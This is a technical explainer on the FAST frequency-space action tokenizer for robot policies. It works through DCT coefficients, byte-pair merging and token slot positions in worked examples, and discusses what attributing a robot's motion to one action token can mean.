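# What a single token means in FAST, the frequency-based action tokenizer for robot policies

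## Robot actions as tokens, and what it means to attribute a decision to one

FAST, short for Frequency-space Action Sequence Tokenization, is a method for writing robot motion as a short string of discrete symbols called tokens. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *FAST* so that the kind of neural network that writes text one token at a time could also write movements. Someone who wants to know why a robot moved as it did can then ask what a single token contributed, such as whether it sent the arm to the left or closed the gripper too early. In older schemes, this question had an easy first answer because each token stood for one joint at one moment. A FAST token can affect several joints at once, over nearly the whole second of motion that the string describes.

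### Policies that write their actions

A policy is the part of a robot's software that turns observations into commands. A vision-language-action policy starts as a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text, and is then trained further on recordings of robots to adapt it to control. According to *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), the usual inputs are camera images, the current joint positions and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen", and the usual outputs are commands for the joints or the hand.

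Such a policy typically predicts a block of future commands at once, known as an action chunk. The chunk is a table of H timesteps by D action dimensions, each of which is one commanded quantity, such as the velocity of one joint or the opening of the gripper. Physical Intelligence, the robotics company behind FAST, puts the usual length at 3 to 5 timesteps for crude systems and 20 to 50 for fast, dexterous ones. A two-armed robot with 14 action dimensions that takes 50 commands a second needs 700 numbers for one second of motion. According to Pertsch and colleagues, predicting these numbers together keeps the motion consistent over time and limits the build-up of small errors. The robot does not have to carry out the whole chunk. In Ai and colleagues' system, the policy predicts 50 steps, the robot executes 15 or 25 of them, and the policy then predicts again from new images.

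There is more than one way to produce those numbers, and one is to borrow the procedure that language models use for text. The network takes in everything so far, assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats. This is autoregressive generation. In a policy, "everything so far" means the images, the instruction and the action tokens already written. If o stands for the images and instruction and T₁ to Tₙ for the action tokens, the probability of a whole string is a product:

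p(T₁, …, Tₙ | o) = p(T₁ | o) × p(T₂ | o, T₁) × … × p(Tₙ | o, T₁, …, Tₙ₋₁)

Most autoregressive policies use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. When the string of tokens is complete, a fixed procedure converts it back into commands. Each action token therefore contributes to the motion through that conversion, and it is also part of the input from which the policy computes every later token.

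Pertsch and colleagues overwrote the least used entries in the vision-language model's vocabulary to make room for actions. Their policy, π0-FAST, therefore produces a piece of motion the same way the original model produced a piece of a word.

### One token per joint per moment

The older scheme, binning, divides the range of values that each action dimension covers in the training data into equal bins, usually 256, and a token gives the number of the bin. Three early token-based policies, RT-1, RT-2 and OpenVLA, all used binning, according to *BiCAT* (2026). OpenVLA writes seven tokens per timestep: three for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

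This makes a token easy to interpret. If a policy with seven action dimensions writes a chunk by binning, the 24th token always belongs to the fourth timestep and the third dimension. Changing that token from bin 128 to bin 140, while keeping the other tokens the same, changes the third dimension at the fourth timestep by about 5% of its range and leaves all other commands unchanged.

Giving each timestep its own tokens causes problems when the robot takes many commands per second. If a joint sweeps steadily through half its range, or 128 bins, in one second, its successive tokens lie about 26 bins apart at 5 commands per second and fewer than 3 apart at 50. At 800, most tokens repeat the previous value. A network can then score well in training by copying that value, while learning little about where the arm should go. Pertsch and colleagues argue that the training signal from a token is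 proportional to the information it adds to the tokens before it, which for a smooth motion shrinks towards zero as the timesteps get shorter.

The researchers demonstrated the effect on a toy problem. A small autoregressive network received four random points and had to predict the smooth curve (a cubic spline) that passes through them. They divided the curve's values into 256 bins and sampled it at different rates, from 25 to 800 timesteps per sequence. Raising the rate did not change the curves, so the underlying task was no harder. The network predicted well at low rates, but its error climbed steeply as the rate rose, until it just copied the first value and produced a flat line. When the researchers encoded the same curves as cosine-transform tokens, the error stayed low at every rate.

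A test with a one-dimensional curve and a small network is much simpler than controlling a robot, but the results on real arms were similar. Policies with binned tokens made no progress at clearing a table at 20 commands per second or folding shirts at 50.

### What FAST does instead

FAST first scales each action dimension to a standard range and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the dimension's values over the chunk as a sum of slow and fast waves. It multiplies the coefficients by 10 and rounds them to integers, so many small ones become zero. It then flattens the H times D integers into one list, with the slowest waves of all the dimensions first, and merges frequent runs of integers into single tokens by byte-pair encoding, a compression method also common for text. Decoding reverses these steps. Hugging Face's introduction, *π0 and π0-FAST* (2025), describes the reconstruction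 as lossless, which is not quite right because the rounding permanently discards some detail.

The saving is large, above all for fast robots. These are the average token counts that Pertsch and colleagues report for one-second chunks, at similar reconstruction accuracy:

| Recorded motions | Action dimensions | Commands per second | Tokens with binning | Tokens with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
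| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Table bussing | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Shirt folding | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

Binning produces H times D tokens, so its count grows with the command rate. The FAST count stays near 30 tokens per arm for all but the slowest dataset, which suggests it depends more on the complexity of the movement than on the number of samples.

Some of the improvement must come from converting the actions to waves, not just from shortening the token strings. The toy problem alone doesn't show this, because the binned curves also got longer as the sampling rate rose. But when the team left out the merging step, the policy again had to write hundreds of tokens per chunk, and it did worse than with full FAST but still better than with binning.

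The table also gives a reason for caution when interpreting a token. Before merging, FAST has as many integers as binning has tokens, so an average FAST token stands for 3.6 integers in DROID and about 13 in shirt folding. Each integer describes a wave that runs through the entire chunk. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2026) note in *VSpark*, a study of how to speed up such policies, that the motion can be recovered only after the whole string of tokens has been decoded.

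### Four questions about one token

Suppose a robot knocks over a cup, and an engineer suspects that the third token of the chunk the robot was executing caused it. That claim can mean at least four things.

The engineer might want to know which part of the motion the token sets while the other tokens stay fixed. She can decode the string, swap the token for another, decode again and subtract one motion from the other. The difference is the token's direct effect. Measuring it takes only the tokenizer, without camera images or a neural network. With binning, the direct effect is always on one action dimension at one timestep. With FAST, it depends on which integers the token stands for and where they land in the list. Yoo and colleagues found that 18% of single-token swaps in complete FAST strings did not decode to a valid action, so the direct effect of those swaps can't be measured.

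Or she might ask what the robot would have done if the policy had written a different token there and continued from it. To find out, she keeps the earlier tokens, swaps that one, and lets the policy generate the rest again from the same images. The resulting change in the motion is the total effect, which can be far larger than the direct effect, even under binning. Suppose an early token starts the arm towards the left side of the cup. Swapping it and holding the rest fixed makes one joint twitch for a fiftieth of a second, but if the policy generates the rest again, it may take the arm around the right side, because every later token follows from a movement that has already begun in that direction.

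Suppose instead that a FAST token stands for the integers 3 and 0, and its replacement stands for 3 alone. With the other tokens fixed, the direct effect is undefined, because the list is one integer short and the decoder cannot rebuild the chunk. The total effect could still be zero, because a policy that continues from the replacement could supply the missing 0 as a separate token and produce exactly the original motion. *TOAST* (2026) builds a training method on this kind of redundancy, where several token strings can encode the same movement.

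A third question is which image regions, instruction words or earlier action tokens gave the token a high probability. These may have little to do with what the token sets. In the spline experiment, the failed network's 500th token set the height of the curve at the 500th timestep. If the network was merely copying, that token was likely because of the identical tokens before it, and the four points that defined the correct curve had almost no influence by then. An engineer who looked only at what influenced that token would conclude that the points did not matter, even though they could have mattered a great deal to the first token.

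Finally, she can look inside the network to find which layers, attention heads or individual neurons raise the token's score above the alternatives. (Attention heads carry information from one position in the input to another.) This kind of analysis only shows what favors a vocabulary entry, and in FAST an entry does not specify a motion on its own. If the same entry applies to a slow shoulder wave in one string and a fast wrist wave in another, then a neuron that reliably raises its score has no single physical meaning.

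None of these is the only correct reading of "attribution", and I would not expect one to substitute for another. Anyone who claims that a token "caused" the spill should therefore say what they held fixed.

### Which robots still execute FAST tokens

All four questions assume that the robot's motion is decoded from the tokens, which is not true of many recent policies. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning*, distinguish two current uses of action tokens. In an autoregressive policy, the network generates the tokens and a decoder turns them into commands. In what they call token co-training, the vision-language model learns to predict the tokens during training, but a separate network, the action expert, produces the commands.

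π0-FAST belongs to the autoregressive group, and so does StarVLA-FAST. Yoo and colleagues ran both in November 2026. Hugging Face distributes a version of π0-FAST in its LeRobot library, and Hugging Face's *π0 fast (PI0Fast)* confirms that its actions come from next-token prediction. FAST also remains a common baseline in research. In *ELMO* (2026), for instance, a small policy called SmolVLA writes ten timesteps as FAST tokens and executes all ten. These baselines vary in quality. In an offline check for *ReAT* (2026), 251 of 300 strings that a FAST policy wrote by greedy decoding had the wrong number of coefficients and could not be decoded, although all 300 strings made from human demonstrations decoded without trouble.

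Physical Intelligence's newer models have moved to co-training. In π0.7, as Ai and colleagues explain, FAST tokens train the vision-language model, and an action expert generates the 50-step chunk by flow matching, which refines random noise into a complete motion in a few passes. Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) place π0.5 and MolmoAct2 in the same family of recipes in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* Speed is a large part of the appeal. Pertsch and colleagues measured about 750 milliseconds per chunk for π0-FAST, against 100 for the flow-matching π0 on the same type of graphics card.

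In a co-trained policy, no token is decoded into the executed action, so there is no direct or total effect to measure. The tokens still affect the policy through training. In driving experiments, Hancock and colleagues found that when the vision-language model was not trained on action tokens, letting the expert's training signal reach it cut the trajectory error by roughly a quarter. With token training, that extra signal made little difference, which suggests that the model had already learned much of what the expert needed from the tokens. An engineer could still study which FAST token such a model would predict, and why, but the answer would describe what the model has learned rather than explain the arm's movement, which comes from the expert's output.

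## How one frequency coefficient shapes the motion

A FAST token often represents several integers, so its effect is easier to understand once you know what a single integer does to the motion.

### From commands to integers

To scale an action dimension, Pertsch and colleagues find the 1st and 99th percentiles of its values in the training data, P₁ and P₉₉, and map them to −1 and 1. A raw command x becomes

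a = 2(x − P₁) / (P₉₉ − P₁) − 1

Pertsch and colleagues use percentiles instead of the minimum and maximum because large robot datasets contain occasional extreme values, which would otherwise squeeze ordinary commands into a narrow band. The released code doesn't clip those values, so a normalized command can fall outside the range −1 to 1. They recommend the same normalization, with one-second chunks, to users of FAST+, the general-purpose version of the tokenizer that they trained on a million recorded chunks.

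The discrete cosine transform comes next, separately for each dimension. If a₀ to a_(H−1) are the normalized commands of one dimension, its coefficient number k is

Cₖ = sₖ × Σₜ aₜ cos(π(2t + 1)k / 2H)

where t and k both run from 0 to H − 1, s₀ = √(1/H), and sₖ = √(2/H) for every other k. H commands therefore give H coefficients. For k = 0 the cosine equals 1 throughout, so C₀ is just the average command multiplied by √H. The wave for k = 1 makes half a cycle, falling once from a peak to a trough over the chunk. Each further k adds another half cycle, until the fastest wave changes sign at every step.

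This version of the transform is the orthonormal DCT-II. "Orthonormal" means that the squares of the coefficients add up to the same total as the squares of the commands. The inverse uses the same cosines and factors:

aₜ = Σₖ sₖ Cₖ cos(π(2t + 1)k / 2H)

The only loss comes from rounding, nₖ = round(10 Cₖ), where 10 is the usual rounding scale. Any coefficient smaller than 0.05 in magnitude becomes zero. In a ten-step chunk, that removes waves with an amplitude below about 0.022, or roughly 1% of the distance from −1 to 1. A larger rounding scale would keep more of them but produce more tokens. Pertsch and colleagues used 10 for every tokenizer they fitted to a single dataset, and they report that the exact value matters little.

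### What changing an integer by 1 does

To decode, the robot's software divides the integers by 10 and applies the inverse transform:

decoded aₜ = Σₖ (sₖ nₖ / 10) cos(π(2t + 1)k / 2H)

This is a sum with one term per integer. Raising nₖ by 1 adds (sₖ / 10) cos(π(2t + 1)k / 2H) to the command at each step t, whatever the other integers are. Raising it by 3 adds three times as much. The other action dimensions stay the same.

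For a ten-step chunk, these are the amounts that four of the ten waves add, in normalized units:

| Step t | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.026 | −0.020 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.020 | −0.026 | −0.040 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.007 | −0.043 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.032 | −0.007 | −0.043 | −0.044 |
| 6 | 0.032 | −0.020 | −0.026 | 0.040 |
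| 7 | 0.032 | −0.032 | 0 | −0.032 |
| 8 | 0.032 | −0.040 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| 9 | 0.032 | −0.044 | 0.043 | −0.007 |

The mean term, k = 0, shifts all ten commands by 0.032. Each of the other terms is a wave with an amplitude of 0.045, though its samples may not land exactly on the peak.

A coefficient can leave some timesteps unchanged. With H = 10, the waves for k = 2 and k = 6 are both exactly zero at steps 2 and 7. In a 15-step chunk, every odd-numbered wave is zero at the middle step. Where the effect isn't zero, it can still be tiny, as in the 0.007 that the slowest wave adds just before the middle of the chunk.

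One normalized unit corresponds to half the physical distance between the two percentiles. If a joint's velocities mostly lie between −0.6 and 0.6 radians per second, raising its mean integer by 1 in a ten-step chunk increases its velocity by 0.019 radians per second. For a joint with a range of ±1.5, the same change adds 0.047 radians per second. Comparing integers across dimensions, or across robots with different percentiles, is therefore a poor way to tell which one moves the arm more.

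The sum describes the commands, but the robot may not follow them exactly. A joint may hit its limit, or the gripper's controller may treat every positive command as "close." In such cases, an integer's effect on the physical motion can depend on the other integers.

### Low frequency means slow, not early

Pertsch and colleagues put the slow waves first in the list because predicting the overall shape of the motion first made their robots behave more stably. These first integers affect commands throughout the motion, though someone used to binning could easily take them for its first moments. In the table's k = 1 column, the last command changes as much as the first, but in the opposite direction.

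Reversing the order of the steps in a chunk of H steps leaves the even-numbered waves unchanged and flips the sign of the odd-numbered ones. Each coefficient therefore changes steps t and H − 1 − t by the same magnitude, so no single coefficient can act mainly at the start of a chunk.

Conversely, representing an event at one moment takes many coefficients. A ten-step chunk whose first command is 1 and whose other nine are 0 has the integer coefficients 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1. Their waves add up at the first step and nearly cancel at all the others.

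### A reach and a grasp in four steps

Consecutive commands can change gradually or abruptly, and a small example chunk with four timesteps and two action dimensions shows both. The first dimension is a joint whose commands rise steadily, and the second is a gripper that switches from open (−1) to closed (1) between the second and third steps.

| | Joint | Gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
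| Coefficients × 10 | 8, −4.46, 0, −0.32 | 0, −18.48, 0, 7.65 |
| Integers | 8, −4, 0, 0 | 0, −18, 0, 8 |
| Decoded commands | 0.14, 0.29, 0.51, 0.66 | −0.96, −1.01, 1.01, 0.96 |

The joint's mean coefficient is its average command, 0.4, times √4, which gives 0.8, or the integer 8 when scaled by 10. The other integer, −4, produces the rise. In the decoded first step, the 8 contributes 8 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.4 and the −4 contributes −4 × 0.707 × 0.924 / 10 = −0.26, for a total of 0.14 instead of the original 0.1. Two integers are enough for the whole movement because a steady rise is close to a single slow wave.

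The gripper's average is zero, so its first coefficient is correctly 0, and the −18 makes a smooth slope from open to closed. The 8, which belongs to the fastest wave, turns that slope into an abrupt change. Setting it to 0 changes the decoded gripper commands to about −1.18, −0.49, 0.49 and 1.18. If the gripper follows the commanded position, it is already a quarter closed at the second step and only three quarters closed at the third. If its controller only checks whether the command is above zero, the gripper still closes on time and the change has no effect.

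Fast waves can carry useful motion as well as jitter. Pertsch and colleagues describe high-frequency components as reflecting sharp jumps, and a grasp is a sharp jump that the task depends on. For the joint's smooth rise, by contrast, the fastest wave's coefficient was so small that it rounded to zero.

No single integer in the list stands for the moment of the grasp either, because the timing depends on how the four waves combine. If the gripper closes one step later, so that its commands are −1, −1, −1 and 1, all four integers change, from 0, −18, 0, 8 to −10, −13, 10, −5.

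In a longer chunk, waves with very different coefficients can contribute equally to a single step. Suppose a ten-step gripper command switches from −1 to 1 halfway through. Only the five odd-numbered waves have nonzero coefficients, which become the integers −29, 10, −6, 5 and −5, from the slowest wave to the fastest. Before rounding, each of these waves contributes exactly −0.2 to the last step before the switch.

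In *ActionCodec2*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare FAST with their own tokenizer, which gives each control step its own tokens. When a FAST policy writes a string that decodes to too few integers, they add zeros at the end, and when it decodes to too many, they cut off the surplus. They argue that this repair changes the motion little because the coefficients shrink towards zero at high frequencies. The repair improved their FAST policies, which otherwise held still for the whole chunk.

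Their argument is correct for the joint in the example. For the gripper, losing the last integer moves the two middle commands by about half a unit each. The four-step example exaggerates the error, but in the ten-step switch, losing the last integer still weakens the command on each side of the switch by about 0.22.

A missing integer does more damage when it belongs earlier in the list. With both dimensions interleaved, the four-step chunk is 8, 0, −4, −18, 0, 0, 0, 8. Each slot in this list always stands for the same wave in the same dimension. If the policy leaves out the first 0 and the software adds one at the end, every later integer moves one slot earlier. The joint then gets 8, −18, 0, 8 and the gripper gets −4, 0, 0, 0. After decoding, the joint jumps from about −0.6 to 1.4, while the gripper stays at −0.2, a little less than half closed.

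### When the robot executes only part of the chunk

These effects span the whole predicted chunk, but the robot may execute only part of it. The policy that Pertsch and colleagues trained on DROID, a large collection of recordings from one type of arm, predicts 15 steps and executes either 8 or all 15 before it processes new images. In Dong and colleagues' simulated tasks, the policy predicts 20 steps and executes 10.

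Predicting more steps than the robot will execute can be useful. *Mixture of Horizons in Action Chunking* (2026) explains that planning many steps ahead helps a robot stay on course toward a distant goal, while planning fewer steps allows more precise motion. Its method plans at several lengths at once and blends the results. Chunk length also changes the frequency a coefficient represents. At 15 commands per second, the wave for k = 3 makes 1.5 cycles per second in a 15-step chunk but 0.75 in a 30-step one.

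Suppose the robot in the four-step example executes two steps and then predicts again. The gripper receives −0.96 and −1.01, so it stays open. The closing encoded by the −18 and the 8 happens only if the next chunk also includes it. Both coefficients still affect the executed commands, which would be −1.18 and −0.49 without the 8. An engineer who decodes the full chunk might wrongly report that the 8 "closes the gripper sharply", even though the gripper stays open during the two executed steps.

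Stopping early can also change which coefficients determine where the arm ends up. The DROID policy commands joint velocities, so the distance a joint travels depends on the sum of its commands. Over a full chunk, each wave except the mean sums to zero. If the joint follows its commands exactly, changing the coefficient of any of those waves alters its path but not its final position.

The cancellation fails when the robot executes only half a chunk. If it executes five steps of a ten-step chunk, raising the mean integer by 1 adds 0.158 to the sum of the commands, and raising the integer for k = 1 adds 0.143, so the slow wave moves the stopping point almost as much as the mean does. If a policy commands positions instead of velocities, the final position is the last executed command, and any wave that isn't zero at that step can shift it.

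### Rounding waves when the tolerance applies to steps

Another problem with rounding is that accuracy requirements usually apply to each time step, while FAST rounds frequency coefficients. For example, the hand might have to stay within 5 mm of its intended path at every step, but a small error in one coefficient spreads over the whole chunk.

For two timesteps, the error can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the first step's error on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. If the error at each step has the same limit, the allowed points fill an upright square. Rounding the two coefficients also confines the error to a square, but the transform rotates that square by 45 degrees. To fit inside the upright square, the rotated one can have only half the area. Covering the same set of motions then takes twice as many squares, which requires one extra bit for every two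 steps. With H steps, the squares become H-dimensional cubes, and the mismatch grows as H increases.

Dong and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They consider any tokenizer that applies the cosine transform to a path and rounds all the coefficients of one dimension with the same scale. They ask how many bits it needs to keep the error at every step within a tolerance ε, for every path the robot could possibly follow. They compare this with a scheme that gives each step its own symbol and corrects earlier errors as it goes. Let b be the furthest the robot can move in one step along one dimension, and β = b/ε. If β is greater than 2 in all d dimensions, the transform needs at least

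(d/2) log₂(H/2) − Σ log₂(1 + 2/β)

more bits per step, where the sum runs over the dimensions. Their example is an arm that moves up to 80 mm per step with a tolerance of 5 mm, so β = 16. Coding each step separately takes 4.09 bits per dimension, or about 12.3 for the three directions of space. The transform adds at least 2.4 bits per step for 8-step chunks and at least 6.9 for 64-step chunks.

The proof constructs a worst case, which FAST's own numbers can illustrate. If all ten coefficients of a ten-step chunk are just under 0.05, they all round to zero and the decoder produces no motion. But the original command at the first step was almost 0.15, because every wave is positive there and their values add up. Rounding that command directly to the nearest 0.1 would have given an error of at most 0.05. The condition that β be greater than 2 ensures that the robot can physically follow such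 a path.

The result counts against FAST only at the worst step of the worst path. The root-mean-square error over the chunk stays at or below 0.05 whether or not the cube is turned. The path in the example is a brief jerk at the first step, which is rare in recordings of smooth arm movements. The theorem's bit count also excludes the savings from merging integers into tokens, which is so effective because smooth motion produces long runs of zeros. The theorem doesn't cover a tokenizer that rounds slow waves more finely than fast ones. It does establish that FAST's rounding needs more bits than a step-by-step scheme to guarantee a given accuracy at each step.

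Dong and colleagues also measured errors by encoding demonstrations from the simulated LIBERO tasks, decoding them and replaying the decoded actions without feedback. FAST reproduced individual actions to within 1 mm, but the hand drifted about 40 mm off course per episode, and 90% of the replays succeeded. With ActionCodec2, the drift stayed under 5 mm and 97% succeeded.

The formula for the waves helps explain the drift. In LIBERO, each command is a small displacement, so errors accumulate from step to step. By the end of a fully executed chunk, the errors in all the other waves have cancelled, leaving only the rounding error of the mean coefficient. In a 20-step chunk, this error can reach 0.22 normalized units, and FAST encodes the next chunk without correcting for it. ActionCodec2 corrects for it because its encoder tracks the position the decoded path has reached. A policy running on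 a robot can also correct some of the drift, unlike the replays, because it receives new images before each chunk.

### What the policy would have written instead

All of these calculations give direct effects, and the total effect can be quite different. In the four-step example, the gripper's integers are 0, −18, 0, 8. Changing the first to −10 directly lowers all four commands by 0.5, to about −1.46, −1.51, 0.51 and 0.46. The gripper then closes on time but only about three quarters of the way, which might let a cup slip. But −10 is also the first gripper integer of the chunk that closes one step later, −10, −13, 10, −5. A policy that outputs −10 might well continue with −13, 10, −5, and the gripper would then close completely, one step late.

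The formulas give the decoded motion in both cases, but they can't predict which of the two the policy would have produced.

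## What the released tokenizer shows about the contents of a token

A coefficient's effect on the motion depends on its slot, but FAST tokens don't include slot numbers. The decoder expands each token into coefficients, in order, and fills the slots from first to last. The same token can therefore set a joint's average speed in one chunk and a high-frequency part of the gripper's motion in another.

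The whole procedure is in one short Python file, *processing_action_tokenizer.py*, which Karl Pertsch uploaded with the version of FAST for DROID. Pertsch and colleagues include a file of the same name in their release of FAST+. The DROID file contains the encoder, the decoder and a routine for fitting a tokenizer to new recordings. Fitting determines the range of integers in the recordings and which neighboring integers to merge, while the other steps are fixed arithmetic.

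### From integers to characters

After the cosine transform and rounding, a chunk is a table of integers with a row for each frequency and a column for each action dimension. The encoder reads this table row by row, so the means of all the dimensions come first, then their slowest waves, and so on. For the four-step reach and grasp, the result is:

| Slot | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
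| Integer | 8 | 0 | −4 | −18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Dimension | joint | gripper | joint | gripper | joint | gripper | joint | gripper |
| Wave (k) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The integer 8 appears twice. In slot 0 it sets the joint's mean, and in slot 7 it sets the gripper's fastest wave.

In any chunk, dividing the slot number by D gives the wave number k as the quotient and the dimension as the remainder, with slots, waves and dimensions all counted from 0. With seven dimensions, 16 divided by 7 is 2 with remainder 2, so slot 16 holds the third dimension's coefficient for k = 2.

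Byte-pair encoding software takes text as input, so the encoder turns each integer into a character. It subtracts the smallest integer found during fitting and looks up the result in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. If the smallest integer was −104, then 0 becomes character 104, which is the letter h. An 8 becomes p, −4 becomes d and −18 becomes V, so the reach and grasp becomes "phdVhhhp".

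When a new chunk contains an integer below that minimum, the encoder raises it to the minimum. This weakens an unusually strong negative wave before the encoder produces any tokens. The code has no matching limit for large positive integers.

### How neighbors become one token

The fitting routine starts with single characters. It counts how often each pair of adjacent symbols occurs in the recordings, gives the most frequent pair its own vocabulary entry, and replaces the pair with that entry wherever it occurs. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary is full or no pair occurs more than once. Pertsch and colleagues used 1,024 entries for each single-dataset tokenizer. FAST+ has 2,048, according to *Best Practice for the FAST Tokenizer*, a user's guide.

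Single integers take up part of the 1,024-entry vocabulary. If they run from −104 to 95, they need 200 entries, which leaves at most 824 for merges. With a rounding scale of 100 instead of 10, they would need about 2,000 entries, and the code would not build a vocabulary that small.

To encode a new chunk, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. A toy vocabulary might have learned (0,0) first, then (0,0,0), (8,0) and (−4,−18). In the reach and grasp, the first merge joins two of the three consecutive zeros and the second adds the third. The last two merges join the 8 to the 0 after it and the −4 to the −18. The eight integers become four tokens: (8,0), (−4,−18), (0,0,0) and 8.

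The token (8,0) sets the means of both the joint and the gripper, and (−4,−18) sets the slowest wave of both. Pertsch and colleagues intended merges to capture such frequent combinations across dimensions, but a merge can only join neighbors in the list. Dong and colleagues give the example of a hand that moves along the vertical axis while turning around it. If the action vector lists three translations, three rotations and the gripper, the vertical translation comes third and the rotation around the vertical axis comes sixth. A token can include both only if it also sets the two rotations between them.

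No other order would solve this for every pair, because seven dimensions form 21 pairs and only six are neighbors within a frequency. The last dimension is also next to the first dimension of the following frequency, so a token can combine the gripper's mean with the slowest wave of the first translation. Dong and colleagues' tokenizer merges symbols regardless of their order, which reduced its token count by 6.6% to 10.7% on held-out recordings. Its symbols describe individual time steps, so the reduction could differ for FAST's coefficients.

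One token may set both the third and the fourth joint only because their columns are adjacent in the dataset, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the robot coordinates them. Reordering the columns and refitting the tokenizer would group the integers differently, even though the recorded movements stayed the same.

Tokens can also span frequencies. With seven dimensions, any token of eight or more integers includes at least one dimension at two frequencies. Pertsch and colleagues considered another order, in which all the frequencies of one dimension come before the next dimension. The reach and grasp would then be 8, −4, 0, 0, 0, −18, 0, 8, and a merge would more often join several frequencies of a single joint.

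### Zeros that take up space

Rounding leaves many zeros in the list, and BPE compresses runs of them into single tokens. A token made only of zeros means that the waves in its slots were weak enough to round to zero. In a 15-step DROID chunk, a run of 42 zeros covers six frequencies in each of the seven dimensions.

Runs of zeros make the average token length misleading. The 29 tokens in a DROID chunk average 3.6 integers each, but if one of them covers 50 zeros, the other 28 average about two.

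A run of zeros adds nothing to the decoded motion, so a method that scores tokens by the movement they contribute would give it a score of zero. But its length determines which slots all later tokens fill. If the policy outputs a run that is one zero too short in the middle of the string, all the integers after it shift one slot earlier. A run at the end of the string must fill exactly the remaining slots.

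### The same token in a different slot

Returning to the toy vocabulary, a policy might write the reach and grasp as (8,0), (−4,−18), (0,0), 0, 8. This decodes to the original eight integers. Now replace (8,0) with a plain 8 and (0,0) with (0,0,0). The first change removes an integer and the second adds one, so the list still has eight:

| | Original string | After the two replacements |
|---|---|---|
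| Tokens | (8,0), (−4,−18), (0,0), 0, 8 | 8, (−4,−18), (0,0,0), 0, 8 |
| Joint's integers | 8, −4, 0, 0 | 8, −18, 0, 0 |
| Gripper's integers | 0, −18, 0, 8 | −4, 0, 0, 8 |
| Joint's decoded commands | 0.14, 0.29, 0.51, 0.66 | −0.78, −0.09, 0.89, 1.58 |
| Gripper's decoded commands | −0.96, −1.01, 1.01, 0.96 | 0.02, −0.72, 0.32, −0.42 |

The token (−4,−18) is the same in both strings, but its integers now fill slots 1 and 2 instead of 2 and 3. The −4, which gave the joint its gentle rise, now sets the gripper's mean, and the −18, which closed the gripper, now swings the joint well past its normal maximum of 1. The gripper moves back and forth and never closes fully. The final 8 still sets the gripper's fastest wave because the longer run of zeros before it puts it back in its original slot.

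To know what a token does, you therefore need its identity number and the combined length of all the tokens before it. If token m stands for n_m integers, token i starts at slot

Lᵢ = n₁ + n₂ + … + nᵢ₋₁

Let v₀, v₁ and so on be the integers in token i. Integer vᵣ fills slot q = Lᵢ + r, where Lᵢ is the number of integers in the earlier tokens. Dividing q by D gives the wave number k = ⌊q/D⌋ (q/D rounded down), and the remainder gives the dimension. The integer adds vᵣ times that wave's effect per unit to the dimension's commands. The earlier tokens affect this contribution only through Lᵢ, so it is the same after any two beginnings with the same number of integers, even if they send the arm in opposite directions.

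The toy example needed two replacements because swapping a single token in a complete string keeps the list complete only if the old and new tokens stand for the same number of integers. When they do, every later token keeps its slot, and the swap directly affects only the slots of the swapped token. Shifts like the one in the table can arise when the policy generates the rest of the string again, or when someone looks up the same vocabulary entry in many different chunks. A dictionary that listed (−4,−18) as "move the joint and close the gripper" would be correct only for strings in which the token starts at slot 2.

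The decoder also needs H and D, which the tokens don't contain. If the same eight integers are decoded as two steps of four dimensions, the −4 becomes the third dimension's mean. FAST+ serves robots with different numbers of dimensions, so the same slot can correspond to different waves. A token that starts at slot 14 begins with the first dimension's k = 2 wave on a seven-dimension arm, but with its k = 1 wave on a 14-dimension pair of arms.

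According to Pertsch and colleagues' documentation, users can supply H and D or let the tokenizer save them from its first call. In the DROID code, the tokenizer keeps the saved values after the first decoding, even if the user then encodes chunks of another shape. Decoding then usually fails because the number of integers no longer matches. But a chunk of 20 steps in seven dimensions and a chunk of ten steps in 14 dimensions both make 140 integers, so a decoder that saved the first shape could accept a chunk of the second and return the wrong motion without warning. Anyone studying recordings from several robots can avoid this error by passing H and D explicitly.

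### Many strings for one motion

The decoder receives only the list of integers, so the boundaries between tokens don't affect its output. With the toy vocabulary, including its single-integer tokens, the reach and grasp can be written as 16 different token strings, all of which produce the same commands. There are two ways to write the opening 8 and 0, two ways to write −4 and −18, and four ways to write the three zeros.

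The number of ways to cut a run of zeros into tokens grows quickly in longer chunks. If the vocabulary had a token for every run of up to 20 zeros, a run of 20 could be cut in 524,288 ways. A real vocabulary has tokens for only some of those lengths, but that still leaves many ways to cut the run.

The encoder applies its merges in a fixed order, so it always produces the same one of these strings for a given chunk. With the toy merges, this is the four-token version. A policy learns from the encoder's strings, but it can still output (0,0), 0 where the encoder would output (0,0,0), because the decoder accepts both.

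This complicates the engineer's question about whether the third token made the robot knock over the cup. In the encoder's string, the third token is (0,0,0), which adds no movement. If the policy outputs each integer as its own token, the third token is −4, which makes the joint rise. The robot moves the same way in both cases. A claim about the third token holds for only some of the 16 strings, though all of them have the same integer in slot 2.

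### When one integer takes two symbols

So far, every token has contained whole integers, but the released code doesn't guarantee this. It uses a byte-level tokenizer, which splits characters into bytes before merging them. UTF-8, the usual way to store text, uses one byte for characters 0 to 127 and two for characters 128 to 2,047. In the "phdVhhhp" example, the integer 23 fits in one byte, but 24 becomes character 128 and needs two. If the smallest integer in the recordings were −128 or lower, even 0 would need two.

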